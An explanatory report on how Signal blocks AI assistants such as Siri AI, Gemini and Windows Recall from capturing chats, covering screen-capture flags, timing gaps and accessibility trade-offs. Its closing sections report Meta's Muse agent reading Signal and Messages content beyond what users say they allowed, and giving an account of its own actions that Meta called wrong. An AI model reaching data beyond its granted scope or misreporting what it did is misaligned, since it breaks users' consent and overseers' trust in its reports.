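Apple also lets outside researchers inspect the software. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains how such inspection generally works. The hardware signs a certificate identifying the code it is running, and an auditor checks this against a fingerprint of the published code. Public logs preserve the certificates so that people can later find out what ran on a given day. If a company secretly replaced the code with a version that saved messages, the fingerprints should no longer match.

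Google's counterpart, Private AI Compute, also runs AI models on protected servers. It may not cover every question to Gemini, because the conversations that EFF describes as readable by human reviewers do not have that kind of protection, at least once they are in the history.

EFF's objection starts with end-to-end encryption. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) write in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* that it helps provide "mathematical guarantees" that the company running a messenger can't read the messages. They are less concerned about AI that runs entirely on the phone. If the AI runs on a server, even a protected one, the guarantee depends on the hardware, the code and whether someone competent has checked both.

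Klosowski also warns in the October post that content from a secure messenger may leave the phone without the user's knowledge. Better server security does not solve this. Whittaker's related objection is that the provider still decides how much privacy to guarantee. Attestation can reveal that Apple has changed the code, but it does not let Signal refuse the change.

Recent problems at smaller providers give the technical worry some support. Miller describes a campaign in which the researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in requests to AI companies and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many AI providers, then disconnected three of those providers. One was apparently Phala, which runs AI only on protected hardware. Miller calls this a small sample, and it doesn't establish that anyone broke the hardware, since a request could also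 leak before it reaches the protected machine. The case is a reason not to treat the label "confidential" as proof, but it is weak evidence about Apple, which designs its own chips and servers.

Apple could respond with a strong argument that Private Cloud Compute requires no new trust from Signal users. They already trust Apple with every message, because iOS displays the text, and Apple could change iOS to spy on them if it wanted to. Apple also opens its Private Cloud Compute servers to more outside inspection than most cloud services allow.

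Signal's founder, Marlinspike, also seems to accept that an AI service can be private. He now runs Confer, a chatbot whose conversations only the user can read, according to *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’* (Constantin, 2026). It would be hard to accept the idea from him and still dismiss it when it comes from Apple.

This reply is fairly convincing about whether Apple can read the text, but less convincing about consent. People who type into Confer choose their words and know where they are sending them, but a question to Siri about a group chat may send other people's words to a server. The reply also does not apply to Google if its staff can still read ordinary Gemini conversations.

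EFF's guide proposes a more direct remedy, a mode that keeps all of the assistant's work on the device, and notes that Samsung already offers one. No text would go to a server, so the server's protections would not matter. The assistant would probably give worse answers, especially on older phones. Apple's most powerful on-device model needs at least an iPhone Air or iPhone 17 Pro, while Siri AI runs on phones two generations older. The assistant could also still copy a friend's message into a history on the phone.

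## What the source code shows about how the block works

Signal's code is public, so outsiders can inspect the block far more easily than they can inspect the assistants it is supposed to stop. Two pieces of code matter most: an iPhone change dated 2 November 2026, titled "Add 'Block Siri AI' setting to Settings > Privacy", and the Android file AssistantScreenSecurityObserver.kt, which watches for assistants and controls Screen security. The anoni.net community drew on both for its report of 30 November, *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits*.

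The published code is good evidence of what Signal intends. If Signal wants Screen security to turn on when an assistant requests the screen, a programmer can find that instruction and check its conditions. On Android, outsiders can also compile the code and compare the result with the app in Google's store to confirm that phones run the same program. This is much harder on an iPhone because of how Apple packages apps.

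Signal can only tell iOS or Android to leave a window out of a capture. Whether that happens depends on the operating system's code. Most of iOS is closed source. Android's core is open source, but Gemini is not, and manufacturers such as Samsung and Xiaomi ship their own versions of Android. Signal's code alone therefore can't show whether Gemini on a particular Samsung phone receives a picture of a chat.

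### Block Siri AI on the iPhone

According to Releasebot's *Signal Release Notes*, which collects the notes that accompany each update, Signal released the iPhone setting in version 8.37 on 6 November. This was four days after the code change and two weeks before Whittaker explained it. The note described a "new setting to prevent Siri AI from scanning Signal content" but did not mention that people would no longer be able to take screenshots.

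The setting covers everything inside the app, as well as the App Switcher, the row of thumbnails that appears when someone moves between apps. *Signal Blocks iPhone Screenshots by Default to Keep Siri AI Out of Chats* (Levytam, 2026) reports that it also covers screen recordings. iOS treats screen sharing in a video call as a kind of recording, so someone who wants to share their screen to show a relative how Signal works will probably have to turn the block off first.

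When the user leaves an app, iOS saves a picture of its last screen and shows it as a thumbnail in the App Switcher. A capture of the thumbnails could reveal part of a chat that is no longer open. iOS gives the app a moment to change its display before taking the picture, and Signal was already using that moment to hide chats. Signal's support page, which covers the app as it was before the November change, describes an iPhone setting named Hide Screen in App Switcher that covers the text with a blue screen and the Signal logo.

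Ordinary screenshots are harder to stop. iOS notifies an app of a screenshot only after the user has taken it, and before iOS 27, at least, Apple gave developers no official way to prevent one. Because iOS leaves password fields out of screenshots and recordings, many developers hide other content by putting it in the same kind of field. Neither Whittaker nor the anoni.net report names Signal's technique. If Signal uses this workaround, its block depends on behaviour that Apple has never promised to keep, and an iOS update could break it.

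Pogorelec's test screenshot showed only a Signal logo on a white background, which would fit this technique, because leaving out the chat reveals whatever is behind it. Pogorelec doesn't name the phone, but it was almost certainly an iPhone, because Android normally doesn't save screenshots of protected windows.

This test is good evidence that a person's own screenshots contain no messages. It is weaker evidence about Siri, because Apple makes both Siri and the operating system and could give Siri another way to read the screen. Signal evidently believes that Apple has not done so. VPNLab.io's *Signal blocks Siri AI and Gemini from reading your chats* (2026) restates Signal's reasoning that agents such as Siri AI get their data by capturing the screen, so blocking screenshots keeps them out.

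If Siri also uses the structured description of the screen, it might still be able to read some text despite the block. Signal could not simply delete that description, because blind people need it to use the app with a screen reader. Signal might be able to withhold the text from Siri alone, but only if iOS distinguishes Siri from screen readers. Whittaker is partly asking for that distinction when she demands a proper opt-out.

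The block also applies to people who don't need it. The release note lists iOS 27 as the only condition, and iOS 27 runs on many iPhones that cannot run Siri AI. Signal apparently blocks screenshots by default on an iPhone 12 in Paris, even though the phone is too old for Siri AI and Apple does not yet offer the assistant on iPhones in the European Union. Signal may have preferred a simple rule to a list of models, regions and languages that Apple keeps changing.

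These people don't lose much, since they can turn the setting off under Settings > Privacy. They can also pause it for 10 minutes, as Levytam reports, so they don't have to remember to turn it back on.

### Android's secure-window flag

Android's official way to prevent screenshots is `FLAG_SECURE`, a marker that an app attaches to one of its windows. Google's Android Developers page *Secure sensitive activities* defines it as an instruction to Android not to allow screenshots of the window and not to show it on a non-secure display. A non-secure display is, roughly, one that Android can't rely on to prevent copying. This includes many external screens and the invisible "virtual" displays that software creates to record what appears on them.

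Signal's Screen security setting works by putting this flag on the app's windows. The flag has several effects:

- **Screenshots:** Android saves no picture of the chat.
- **Recordings and screen sharing:** the protected window comes out blank, even if the rest of the screen is visible.
- **Recent apps:** the thumbnail does not show the chat.
- **The phone's assistant:** Android withholds both the image of the window and its text.

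On Android, the setting blocks more than screenshots. An assistant can receive the screen as text or as an image, and Gemini's settings have a switch for each, "Use text from screen" and "Use screenshot". Android's public code also checks for the flag when it prepares the text, a structured description of the screen, and leaves out the window's contents if the flag is set.

Screen security therefore blocks both forms, at least for an assistant that uses Android's standard mechanism. This part of Signal's protection is less well understood on the iPhone, because Apple has not published how Siri obtains the screen.

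The flag applies only to the window it is set on, so developers must set it on every window the app opens, including pop-up dialogs. If Signal's developers missed a window, its contents could still be captured. Outsiders can find this kind of mistake by reading the public code.

The flag also doesn't hide a window from software that has the accessibility permission. If it did, screen readers would stop working. Android Developers' *Enhancing Android security* warns that malicious apps use accessibility features to read passwords and financial details from the screen. Google added a separate protection against this in Android 16, which would have been unnecessary if `FLAG_SECURE` already prevented it.

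The flag also works only if Android enforces it. Google and phone manufacturers can give their own system software permission to capture protected windows, and some of Android's internal tools need such permission to work. There is no evidence that Gemini has this permission, but Signal's code would look the same if it did.

### From an assistant's request to Signal's prompt

Unless the user has already turned on Screen security, Signal's windows on Android start without the flag. Signal adds it in response to an assistant. Whittaker's post and the anoni.net report describe roughly this sequence:

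1. The user opens a chat and calls up an assistant such as Gemini.
2. The assistant requests the contents of the screen. With screen context on, Gemini can do this automatically when someone asks about what is on the screen, without the user sharing a screenshot by hand, as Keverenge (2026) notes in *Signal is blocking screenshots to prevent Gemini and Siri AI from scanning your chats*.
3. Signal detects the request.
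4. Signal turns on Screen security for the whole app, including chats that the assistant did not try to read.
5. A prompt appears, which lets the user turn the setting off again.
6. If the user leaves it on, Signal blocks all screenshots until the user changes the setting. If the user turns it off, the prompt does not return for 90 days.

The anoni.net report does not explain how Signal carries out step 3, but Android offers an obvious method. When someone opens the phone's default assistant, Android notifies the app on screen so that it can supply context, such as the address of a page open in a browser. Signal could use the same notification as a warning that the assistant has been opened.

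This would explain why Whittaker promises the block only on Android versions where Signal can detect an assistant. Software that captures the screen some other way would not trigger the notification. Users have no easy way to find out whether the block works on their phone. If no prompt appears, it could be that no assistant has tried to read the chat or that Signal did not detect the attempt.

It is unclear whether Signal turns on Screen security in time to stop the request that triggered it. Whittaker writes that Signal prevents screenshots "when AI assistants attempt to capture screen data", which suggests that the first attempt fails. The anoni.net report says only that the setting turns on after Signal detects a request.

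If Signal relies on Android's standard notification, the answer may differ for text and images. Android's public code works in this order:

1. Android asks the open app for its structured description.
2. It orders a screenshot almost immediately, without waiting for the app to reply.
3. Inside the app, the notification comes first, and only then does Android's code assemble the text.

Signal would have a chance to set the flag after the notification and before the text is assembled, which would keep the text private. It has no such guarantee for the screenshot, which another part of the operating system takes at about the same time. The outcome could depend on the phone's speed, so the first screenshot might reach the assistant even when Signal works as intended. Every later request should fail.

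One image contains much less than months of chats, but it may include the message the user wanted to keep private. Turning on Screen security manually, under Settings > Privacy, should block the first request too, because the flag is then set on the window before any assistant makes a request.

Someone who turns Screen security off on 1 December to save a picture of a recipe would not see the prompt again for 90 days, until 1 March. The anoni.net report does not specify whether Screen security can still turn itself on during that time. If it can, the user would lose screenshots with no explanation, the confusion Signal was trying to prevent. It seems more likely that Signal leaves the setting off for the whole period, in which case one tap could leave every chat on that phone readable by Gemini for three months.

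Signal had a reasonable motive for the delay, because a prompt every time someone used Gemini would soon annoy people, and many would dismiss it without reading it. But the 10-minute pause on the iPhone is better for someone who only wants one screenshot. If Android offered the same pause, fewer people would turn off the protection for months to save one picture.

Signal also told Android users less about the change in advance. The Android release notes that Releasebot collected from mid-October to 18 November cover stickers, calls and tablet layouts, but not assistants or Screen security. Many Android users may have first learned of the change from the prompt.

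### Why Signal did not block from the start on Android

On the iPhone, a blocked screenshot shows the Signal logo, so the user can guess which app was responsible. On Android there is no picture, so Signal would have to explain what happened, which requires detecting that the user tried to take a screenshot.

Since Android 14, apps have been able to detect when someone presses the screenshot buttons. An app could respond with a message such as "Signal blocks screenshots to keep AI assistants out" and a button to change the setting. But according to Signal's footnote, the app cannot reliably detect the attempt on many phones other than Pixels.

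Signal could have turned on Screen security for everyone and announced the change once, when the app updated, but people who take a screenshot every few weeks would probably have forgotten the announcement by the next time they took one. It could also have blocked screenshots from the start only on Pixels, but then it would have had to explain two different defaults on Android.

Signal waits until the user calls up an assistant before showing its explanation, so the user is sure to be looking at the screen. People who never call up an assistant can still take screenshots and never see a prompt. This avoids the problem on the iPhone, where people without Siri AI lose the ability to take screenshots without any benefit.

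People whose assistants Signal cannot detect get neither the block nor a prompt suggesting it. Because its users expect privacy above all, Signal could reasonably have turned the block on by default and accepted some confusion. It took that approach on Windows 11, where jlund (2025) announced in *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* that Screen security would be on by default.

### The same request on two phones

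Suppose a woman has an iPhone with Siri AI and an Android phone with Gemini, and has a Signal chat with the same friend open on each. The friend has written that a hospital appointment has moved to Thursday at nine and has asked for a lift. The woman tells each assistant, "Add this to my calendar." She uses English on the Android phone because screen context worked only in English as of late November.

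If both measures work as Signal intends, this is what each assistant receives:

| Phone | Setting when she asks | What the assistant receives | Her own screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone | Block Siri AI on (the default) | An image without the chat | Show only the Signal logo |
| iPhone | Block Siri AI off | The visible chat | Work normally |
| Android | Screen security off, first request (the default) | Possibly an image of the chat, before Signal reacts | Work until Signal detects Gemini, then stop |
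| Android | Screen security on, whether automatically or by hand | Neither image nor text | Do not work |
| Android | Screen security off because she dismissed the prompt | Probably the visible chat, for up to 90 days | Work normally |

With Block Siri AI on, Siri should be unable to tell what "this" refers to and would have to ask for the details. The user could then dictate "hospital, Thursday at nine" without sharing the rest of the conversation. This takes perhaps ten seconds longer. If Siri creates the correct event anyway, it must have obtained the text some other way, which would suggest that the block is incomplete.

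Some people will turn the screenshot block off so that Siri can add an appointment from a Signal chat to their calendar. Siri then also sees every other message on the screen at that moment. If they later turn the block back on, Signal can stop new captures but can't remove the calendar event or anything Siri has already kept.

On the Android phone, her first request may succeed or fail. Gemini might add the appointment just as Signal's prompt appears, so the prompt would warn her about something that had already happened. If she keeps Screen security on and asks again, Gemini should fail. If it succeeds, she should check whether it is reusing the first image or its own earlier answer.

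She might instead leave Signal's settings alone and turn off screen context in Gemini. That stops the automatic reading in every app, but she could still share the screen on purpose through Gemini's "Ask about…" option, which ignores the screen context settings, according to the anoni.net report. Signal's Screen security should block that too, because the flag applies to the window however the request begins. On the iPhone, she could add Signal to Excluded Apps and keep Block Siri AI on. That should keep Siri from reading the chat even during a 10-minute pause for screenshots.

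## The earlier case of Microsoft Recall on Windows 11

Signal's phone block was only weeks old in early December 2026, so any assessment of how well it works relies heavily on prediction. Signal's block on Windows 11 dates from May 2025 and has a track record.

### What Recall saves

Recall is a Microsoft feature for Windows 11 that saves frequent screenshots so that users can search their past activity. Someone who remembers seeing a cheap hotel, but not where, can describe it and get back the screen it appeared on. Microsoft's *Manage Recall*, a guide for company IT staff, described roughly this process as of January 2026:

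1. Windows takes a screenshot, which Microsoft calls a snapshot, at intervals while the screen keeps changing. Signal puts the interval at every few seconds.
2. Software on the PC recognises the text and pictures in the snapshot.
3. A filter, on by default, discards the snapshot if it detects sensitive information.
4. Windows encrypts the snapshot and stores it on the PC.
5. The user proves their identity and searches the collection in ordinary language, or scrolls through it on a timeline.

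At one snapshot every five seconds, Recall would produce 720 images in an hour of steady scrolling. Recall doesn't record sound or continuous video, and Microsoft says it can't see the snapshots.

By default, Recall can use 25 GB on a PC with a 256 GB drive and 150 GB on a PC with 1 TB or more. When that space is full, it deletes the oldest snapshots first. Microsoft estimated that 25 GB would hold about three months of activity, according to *Microsoft’s Recall feature is still threat to privacy despite recent tweaks*, a 2025 post by the ad-blocking software company AdGuard.

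AdGuard also pointed out that Recall did not exclude Signal by default and captured disappearing messages. A message the sender had set to disappear after an hour could therefore remain on the recipient's PC for months as a screenshot.

### Withdrawal and return

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024. The first version was on by default and stored its data without encryption, so malicious software on the PC could have read it. After heavy criticism, Microsoft called off the launch it had planned for June.

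According to Microsoft's page for developers, the company described a new security design on 27 September 2024, gave a test version to volunteers on 22 November and released Recall on 25 April 2025. The release was gradual, according to Neowin's *Windows 11 Recall will fail to capture Signal chats*, and covered only Copilot+ PCs, newer computers with a chip for running AI. As late as September 2026, fewer than 10% of Windows 11 PCs could run Recall, according to The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster*.

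The new version was clearly better, because users had to opt in and Microsoft had added the encryption, the identity check and the filter. AdGuard still found weaknesses in 2025. After setup, a PIN was enough to open Recall, and researchers had found that the filter missed some credit card details. The PIN weakness matters most when the threat is someone at home, such as an abusive partner who knows the PIN.

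### A flag made for films

Signal responded on 21 May 2025, less than four weeks after Recall's release. Signal developer Joshua Lund (jlund) announced that Screen security would prevent screenshots of the desktop app and be on by default on Windows 11.

The setting uses a Windows function called `SetWindowDisplayAffinity`, which lets an app tell Windows to show its window on a monitor but leave it out of screen captures. Recall takes its snapshots with the same general screenshot functions as other programs, so the block works on Recall too. Microsoft states in its guide that the window's content "won't show up in Recall or any other screenshot application".

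The mark has two versions. `WDA_MONITOR` leaves an empty window in the copy, while `WDA_EXCLUDEFROMCAPTURE` omits the window. The sentence Signal quoted from Microsoft refers to the second, but SecurityWeek's *Signal Adds Screenshot-Blocker to Thwart ‘Windows Recall’* reported that attempts to capture Signal produce a blank frame, which sounds more like the first. Either version should hide all message text.

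Microsoft calls this a digital rights management (DRM) flag, after the technology that film companies use to prevent copying. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal blocks Microsoft Recall from recalling* compares the effect to taking a screenshot of Netflix, where the film may be missing from the picture. Like a film company, Signal needed a window that the customer can watch but software can't copy. The flag doesn't distinguish between programs, so it also stops users from taking their own screenshots.

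Signal would have preferred to block only Recall, but jlund complained that Microsoft had given app developers no way to do this, calling it "a glaring omission". Microsoft already kept private browser windows out of Recall by default, and jlund argued that private messages deserve at least as much care. The comparison is fair because a chat can easily reveal as much as a browsing session.

Users can exclude any app from Recall, but AdGuard pointed out that if the other person in a chat uses Recall, their PC saves the messages too. Signal turns on Screen security by default, so it also protects the sender's messages on the other person's PC unless that person turns it off.

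When a user turns it off, Signal warns that Windows may capture screenshots "and use them for features that may not be private", and asks the user to confirm. Help Net Security's *Signal blocks Microsoft Recall from screenshotting conversations* pointed out in May 2025 that the warning does not name Recall, so it would also apply to later features. Signal evidently expected such features, as jlund warned in Signal's post that AI agents with broad permissions could "break the blood-brain barrier between applications and operating systems".

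### The accessibility objection

Signal raised the main objection to the flag itself. jlund acknowledged that screen readers, and screen magnifiers for people with poor sight, might not work properly while Screen security is on. Two months later, Shivan Kaul Sahib, who heads privacy and security at the browser company Brave, wrote in *Brave blocks Microsoft Recall by default* that Signal's method breaks screenshots by "legitimate accessibility software like screen-readers".

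The problem is probably worse for magnifiers than for screen readers. Some magnifiers enlarge a copy of part of the screen, and the flag could make that copy blank. Screen readers mostly use a window's structured description, which the flag does not remove. Images are necessary mainly for extra tasks, such as recognising words in a photograph.

Signal answered that the setting is easy to turn off. It also applies to only one computer, so it doesn't affect a contact who uses a screen reader on a Mac. jlund blamed Microsoft for making people choose between privacy and accessibility.

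This is a reasonable answer, although someone whose magnifier shows a blank window may not guess that Signal is the cause. People who need to turn Screen security off can still keep their own PC from saving the chats by leaving Recall off or adding Signal to its list of filtered apps.

As of late 2026, there seem to have been no public reports since then of Signal users' accessibility tools breaking. This is only mildly reassuring, because users who can fix the problem with one switch have little reason to write about it.

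### Brave and AdGuard follow

Two other companies acted against Recall in July 2025, within days of each other, as Kundu, in *Privacy apps Signal, Brave, and AdGuard push back against Windows Recall*, reported. Sahib credited Signal as part of the inspiration for Brave's measure. Each company chose a different method:

| Software | What it stops | The user's own screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Signal Desktop, from May 2025 | All screenshots of Signal | Do not work |
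| Brave 1.81, from July 2025 | Recall in every Brave tab | Work normally |
| AdGuard for Windows 7.21, from July 2025 | Recall on the whole PC | Work normally |

Brave reports every tab to Windows as private, so Recall doesn't capture any of them. Signal can't do this because Microsoft offers that exemption only to browsers. AdGuard's method is the simplest. According to Windows Report's *AdGuard now joins in to block Windows Recall*, its software turns Recall off when the user enables Tracking Protection.

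Brave's method supports Signal's complaint. Windows could already keep a program out of Recall without blocking ordinary screenshots, but Microsoft had chosen not to offer this to messaging apps.

### What Microsoft offered afterwards

Microsoft had not given ordinary app developers that choice by late 2026. In March 2026, it was still advising them on its developer page to use the general flag against screen capture, with separate guidance for browsers. In November, Whittaker still named Microsoft among the companies that offer developers no easy way to restrict AI access.

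By January 2026, administrators at companies that manage their employees' PCs could connect Recall to data loss prevention software, which looks for confidential material and stops it from leaking. If the software flagged a window, Recall would remove that window from the snapshot and keep the rest. Apps could also label their content as sensitive.

This is close to what Signal had asked for, since Recall leaves out one window and the user can still take screenshots. However, an administrator has to set it up, and at that time it worked only with Microsoft's own product, Purview, so it didn't help with a family's laptop. Microsoft had evidently solved much of the technical problem and offered the solution to business customers.

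Microsoft may also be reconsidering the idea behind Recall. Huculak (2026), in *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*, reported on 22 October that the company was testing an AI memory app that saves only what the user selects. The app would not capture chats by accident, though a user could still save a friend's message on purpose.

### Has the Windows block worked?

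Help Net Security reported in May 2025 that Screen security "works as intended", but did not describe a test. By late 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of whether Signal text reaches Recall's store when the setting is on.

A tester could easily check the block by turning Recall on, sending a distinctive phrase in Signal, leaving the chat open for a minute and then searching Recall for the phrase. Users can see what Recall has saved, so they could also notice a failure by accident. The lack of any public report of a failure in eighteen months is therefore some evidence that the block works.

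It is weaker evidence than Microsoft's written statement that the flag keeps content out of Recall, because few people could have noticed. They would have needed a Copilot+ PC with Recall turned on and Signal Desktop installed, and people who install Signal are probably less likely than most to opt in to Recall.

Security researchers have concentrated on breaking into Recall's database. Alexander Hagenah, who had written a tool to extract data from the first version, wrote another, TotalRecall Reloaded, for the redesigned version, according to Slashdot's *'TotalRecall Reloaded' Tool Finds a Side Entrance To Windows 11 Recall Database*, which quoted an April 2026 report by Ars Technica. The BL:UF reported in September that the method needed only an ordinary Windows login and did not break the encryption. Microsoft replied that Recall was working as designed.

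Hagenah studied how safe the snapshots are after Recall saves them, so the work doesn't test Signal's block. But it makes the block more valuable, because Signal messages that never enter Recall's store can't be taken from it.

### What carries over to phones

Recall captures far more than the phone assistants seem to. It keeps saving whatever appears on the screen, even if the user turned it on months ago and has forgotten about it. According to Apple and Google, Siri AI and Gemini read the screen mainly when the user asks for something. During an hour in a Signal chat, Recall could save hundreds of images, while Gemini could capture one or none.

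The phone assistants may send what they read to a server, whereas Recall analyses its snapshots on the PC and keeps them there unless a user in the European Economic Area chooses to export them. Local processing is safer but not automatically private. In a footnote to the 2025 post, jlund gave the example of an AI model on a user's own computer that scans their files to build an advertising profile.

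Recall may take its first snapshot within seconds and without any request from the user, so Signal has to set the flag before the chat appears instead of waiting for a request, as it does on Android.

The Windows case is fairly good evidence that an app can keep its content out of an AI feature that uses the system's ordinary screenshot functions. This evidence applies more to Android, which has a similar flag, than to the iPhone, because Apple has not published an assurance about Siri AI like the one Microsoft gave about Recall.

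The Recall case also suggests that Signal's phone settings could last for years. Signal's help page *Screen Security* still described the Windows block as the default in August 2026, and Microsoft had not offered Signal a replacement. Apple and Google may move faster, since both are in talks with Signal and Apple added Excluded Apps about six weeks after it released Siri AI. But Recall already had a similar list of filtered apps in 2025, so a setting for users does not mean that developers will get one too.

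In 2025, jlund wrote that Signal would have to stop supporting any platform that became unsuitable for private apps. This was a credible threat to Microsoft because people who lost the Windows app would still have Signal on their phones. It would not be a credible threat to Apple and Google together.

The Windows case is a poor guide to how many people will keep the phone block on. People probably take more screenshots of chats on their phones, so they may lose patience with the block sooner. Signal also collects so little data about its users that it may not know how many turned Screen security off on Windows.

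## Tests of AI agents on private messages

The most direct public test of an AI agent on Signal messages appeared on 18 November 2026, two days before Signal announced its phone block. In *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, Paul (2026) reported for Reuters that Meta's agent Muse could get the text of Signal messages on an Android phone and an Apple laptop.

Muse is a third-party agent, so the test doesn't show what Siri AI or Gemini can read. The iPhone setting was already in Signal's code by 2 November, so Signal didn't rush out its block in response to the article. The test is still the best evidence that an agent can access Signal messages in practice, and it shows how much that access depends on the permissions each operating system offers.

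### An agent in Meta's cloud

Meta launched Muse, its personal AI agent, on 8 September 2026, initially only in the United States. Users can give it errands in ordinary language, such as booking a flight or selling a couch, and can connect it to their email, calendar, bank and messaging accounts, the blogger hrbrmstr explains in *Nothing To Be A-Muse-d About* (2026). It also makes unprompted suggestions. Basic use is free, and heavier users pay $20 or $100 a month, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). By mid-November, people had downloaded it more than 10 million times.

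Muse runs in Meta's cloud on a virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software. Any Signal message that Muse reads on a phone therefore presumably travels to a Meta server.

Meta gives each user a separate virtual machine, and a watchdog program called Sentinel reviews Muse's actions before they reach the internet. Meta also promises that Muse asks permission before sensitive actions such as sending an email or buying something. These precautions mostly govern what Muse does with a user's data and do much less to limit what it collects. For example, Muse might never ask permission before reminding a user to answer a friend, because the reminder doesn't involve an email or a purchase.

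Before the agent's public release, some people inside Meta worried that it mismanaged its access to sensitive personal data, Paul reported on launch day.

### What Reuters tested

The November investigation grew out of complaints by Meta staff. Paul reviewed more than two dozen internal posts, many of them from a group where employees report problems to the team building Muse. One employee wrote that Muse on her personal phone had reminded her to respond to a Signal message from her sister. "This seems like an extreme privacy violation," she wrote, adding that she had definitely not given it access to other apps. A colleague who had been similarly surprised replied that Muse had permission to read notifications on Android phones by default.

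Reuters described her post to staff at Signal and at the AI Now Institute, which Whittaker co-founded, and worked with them to reproduce the access. The testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on different operating systems. Constantin (2026), in *An extreme privacy violation*, gives the results for all three:

| Device | Did Muse obtain the messages? | Permission it used |
|---|---|---|
| Android phone | Yes | Access to notifications |
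| Mac | Yes | Accessibility and screenshot tools |
| iPhone | No, the same requests failed | None |

On the Android phone and the Mac, Muse used permissions from its initial setup and bypassed Connector, Meta's tool for linking other services.

Android users can let an app read the notifications of all their other apps, which is how a smartwatch can show incoming messages. Muse could therefore get new messages without opening Signal or seeing the screen, but it couldn't get the older messages stored in the app.

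The Mac permissions potentially give more access, because software that can read and operate other apps' windows could open Signal and scroll back through months of chats.

The iPhone result follows from Apple's design, which isolates each app in a sandbox and gives ordinary apps no general permission to read other apps' notifications or operate their windows. Macs are more open, and Reuters' *Apple says it will flag AI requests for Mac data* (2026) notes that their users can grant an app access to the full disk. On the iPhone, these limits probably meant that Signal's own block made little difference, whether or not the testers had it on. Gemini is an ordinary app on iPhones and should face the same barrier. Siri AI does not face it, so Muse's failure gives no reason to expect Siri to fail.

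Testing three devices is enough to prove that something can happen, but not to show how often it does. Signal and the AI Now Institute also had an interest in the outcome, since both have close ties to Whittaker. That interest matters less here than it would in a risk estimate or a user survey, because they reported that a particular request worked, which other people can check, and Meta explained the access rather than denying it.

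Meta also said that its employees have versions of Muse with some functions that the public version lacks (Ma, 2026, *This seems like an extreme privacy violation*). That could explain some of the strange messages in the internal posts, but it doesn't explain the test results well, because staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute presumably used the public version.

### Reading without a request

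The testers asked Muse to read Signal messages, which the Meta employee had not done. Reuters therefore reproduced the access she described but not the unprompted reminder.

A member of Meta's Superintelligence team offered a partial explanation in the feedback group, saying that built-in prompts push Muse to engage users between sessions and that it appeared to make things up in response. One employee had been chatting with Muse about tides and weather for fishing when it said the employee had $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. The employee had never discussed banking with Muse and feared that the balances belonged to someone else.

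Reuters could not establish whether Muse had invented such details or taken them from other users. Ma writes that the out-of-context messages "were confirmed as hallucinations", but the Meta engineer said only that Muse appeared to be hallucinating. Bot Mutiny's *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026) treats the balances as unresolved.

Muse's reminder about the sister's message was more likely based on a real Signal notification than invented. Given the test results, a built-in prompt probably set Muse looking for something to mention, and it found the notification. Muse could have guessed that the employee had a sister who sends messages, since many people do, but it would have had to guess the app as well, and the employee's complaint makes little sense unless the message existed.

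To check whether Muse reads private messages unprompted, a tester could install it on an Android phone, give it access to notifications and ask it nothing. Over several weeks, a second phone would send that phone Signal messages that seem to need an answer. If Muse brought up any of them, the tester would know it had read them, and could count how often this happened.

If the employee's account is right, the sister's message is a good example of the unrequested capture that Whittaker warns about. But the employee had installed the agent herself, whereas Whittaker mainly objects to agents that come with the phone.

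### What a user agrees to during setup

Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts called the examples "isolated incidents" and said Muse can reach other apps only through permissions people explicitly grant. A Meta spokesperson also told Ma that Android users must opt in to notification access, which is not specific to Muse. On a Mac, users must allow accessibility access and screen recording, then confirm on a settings screen.

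Roberts called the problem "isolated," which is a strange word for something that testers could reproduce on two of three devices. Roberts may have meant that few people had complained. That wouldn't show the problem is rare, because people who never receive an odd reminder have no obvious reason to suspect that Muse reads their notifications.

Meta has a better argument about consent. An ordinary Android app can't grant itself access to notifications, and Android warns the user that an app with this access can read messages. Someone who reads the warning and agrees has been told, in general terms, what may happen. The employee who found the permission on "by default" may have meant that Muse's standard setup leads people to the warning screen, where many agree without much thought. In that case both accounts could be true.

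However, Meta also tells users that they have full control over which apps they connect. A person who connects a calendar but not a messaging app has good reason to think that Muse won't read their messages. The notification permission overrides that choice, even though a person who grants it hasn't necessarily agreed to have their messages read.

The reason a user grants permission also matters. Muse needs to see and operate a Mac to do its job, so a user who wants help with a spreadsheet may have to either grant access that also covers Signal or go without the help. If the same user later says, "Read me my Signal messages," there is little doubt about the user's own consent. An unprompted reminder is much harder to justify by a permission given weeks earlier for something else.

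A broad permission at setup technically authorises the access, but it is weak evidence that the user agreed to have private chats read, and no evidence that the sister agreed. Meta could fix much of this by making Muse avoid any app the user hasn't connected, even when a device permission would allow access. This would be somewhat less convenient for users, because Muse would have to ask before using a notification from a new app.

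Meta's terms of service also make users responsible for what the agent does, and the company warns new users that Muse may make mistakes. To take that responsibility, users need to know what the agent can read.

### The columnist's messages

Jason Aten, a columnist at the business magazine Inc., had made a similar complaint two months earlier. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* quotes Aten's account. Aten had been discussing new iPhones with the co-host of a podcast when Muse sent a notification suggesting that the conversation would make a good column. Muse offered to put together research and flagged a message from Aten's editor about having a column ready for Monday. Aten had never given it permission to read messages and remembered explicitly refusing.

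The messages were in Apple's Messages app on a Mac, not in Signal. Meta replied that Muse could read them only if the user had turned on both its Messages connector and Full Disk Access, a Mac permission that gives an app access to other apps' files. David Singleton, a technical leader at Meta Superintelligence Labs, said turning on Full Disk Access took three steps: granting it in the Mac's settings, confirming it, and restarting Muse. InternetUA's *Заплутався і прочитав* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on TechCrunch's coverage, says he added that even a bug in Muse could not get around those barriers. Aten said that Full Disk Access was off.

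When Aten asked Muse how it had seen the messages, Muse said it had read the notification banners on the Mac. Singleton said this was wrong and that the AI had become confused. An agent's account of its own actions is poor evidence either way, because agents can make up explanations.

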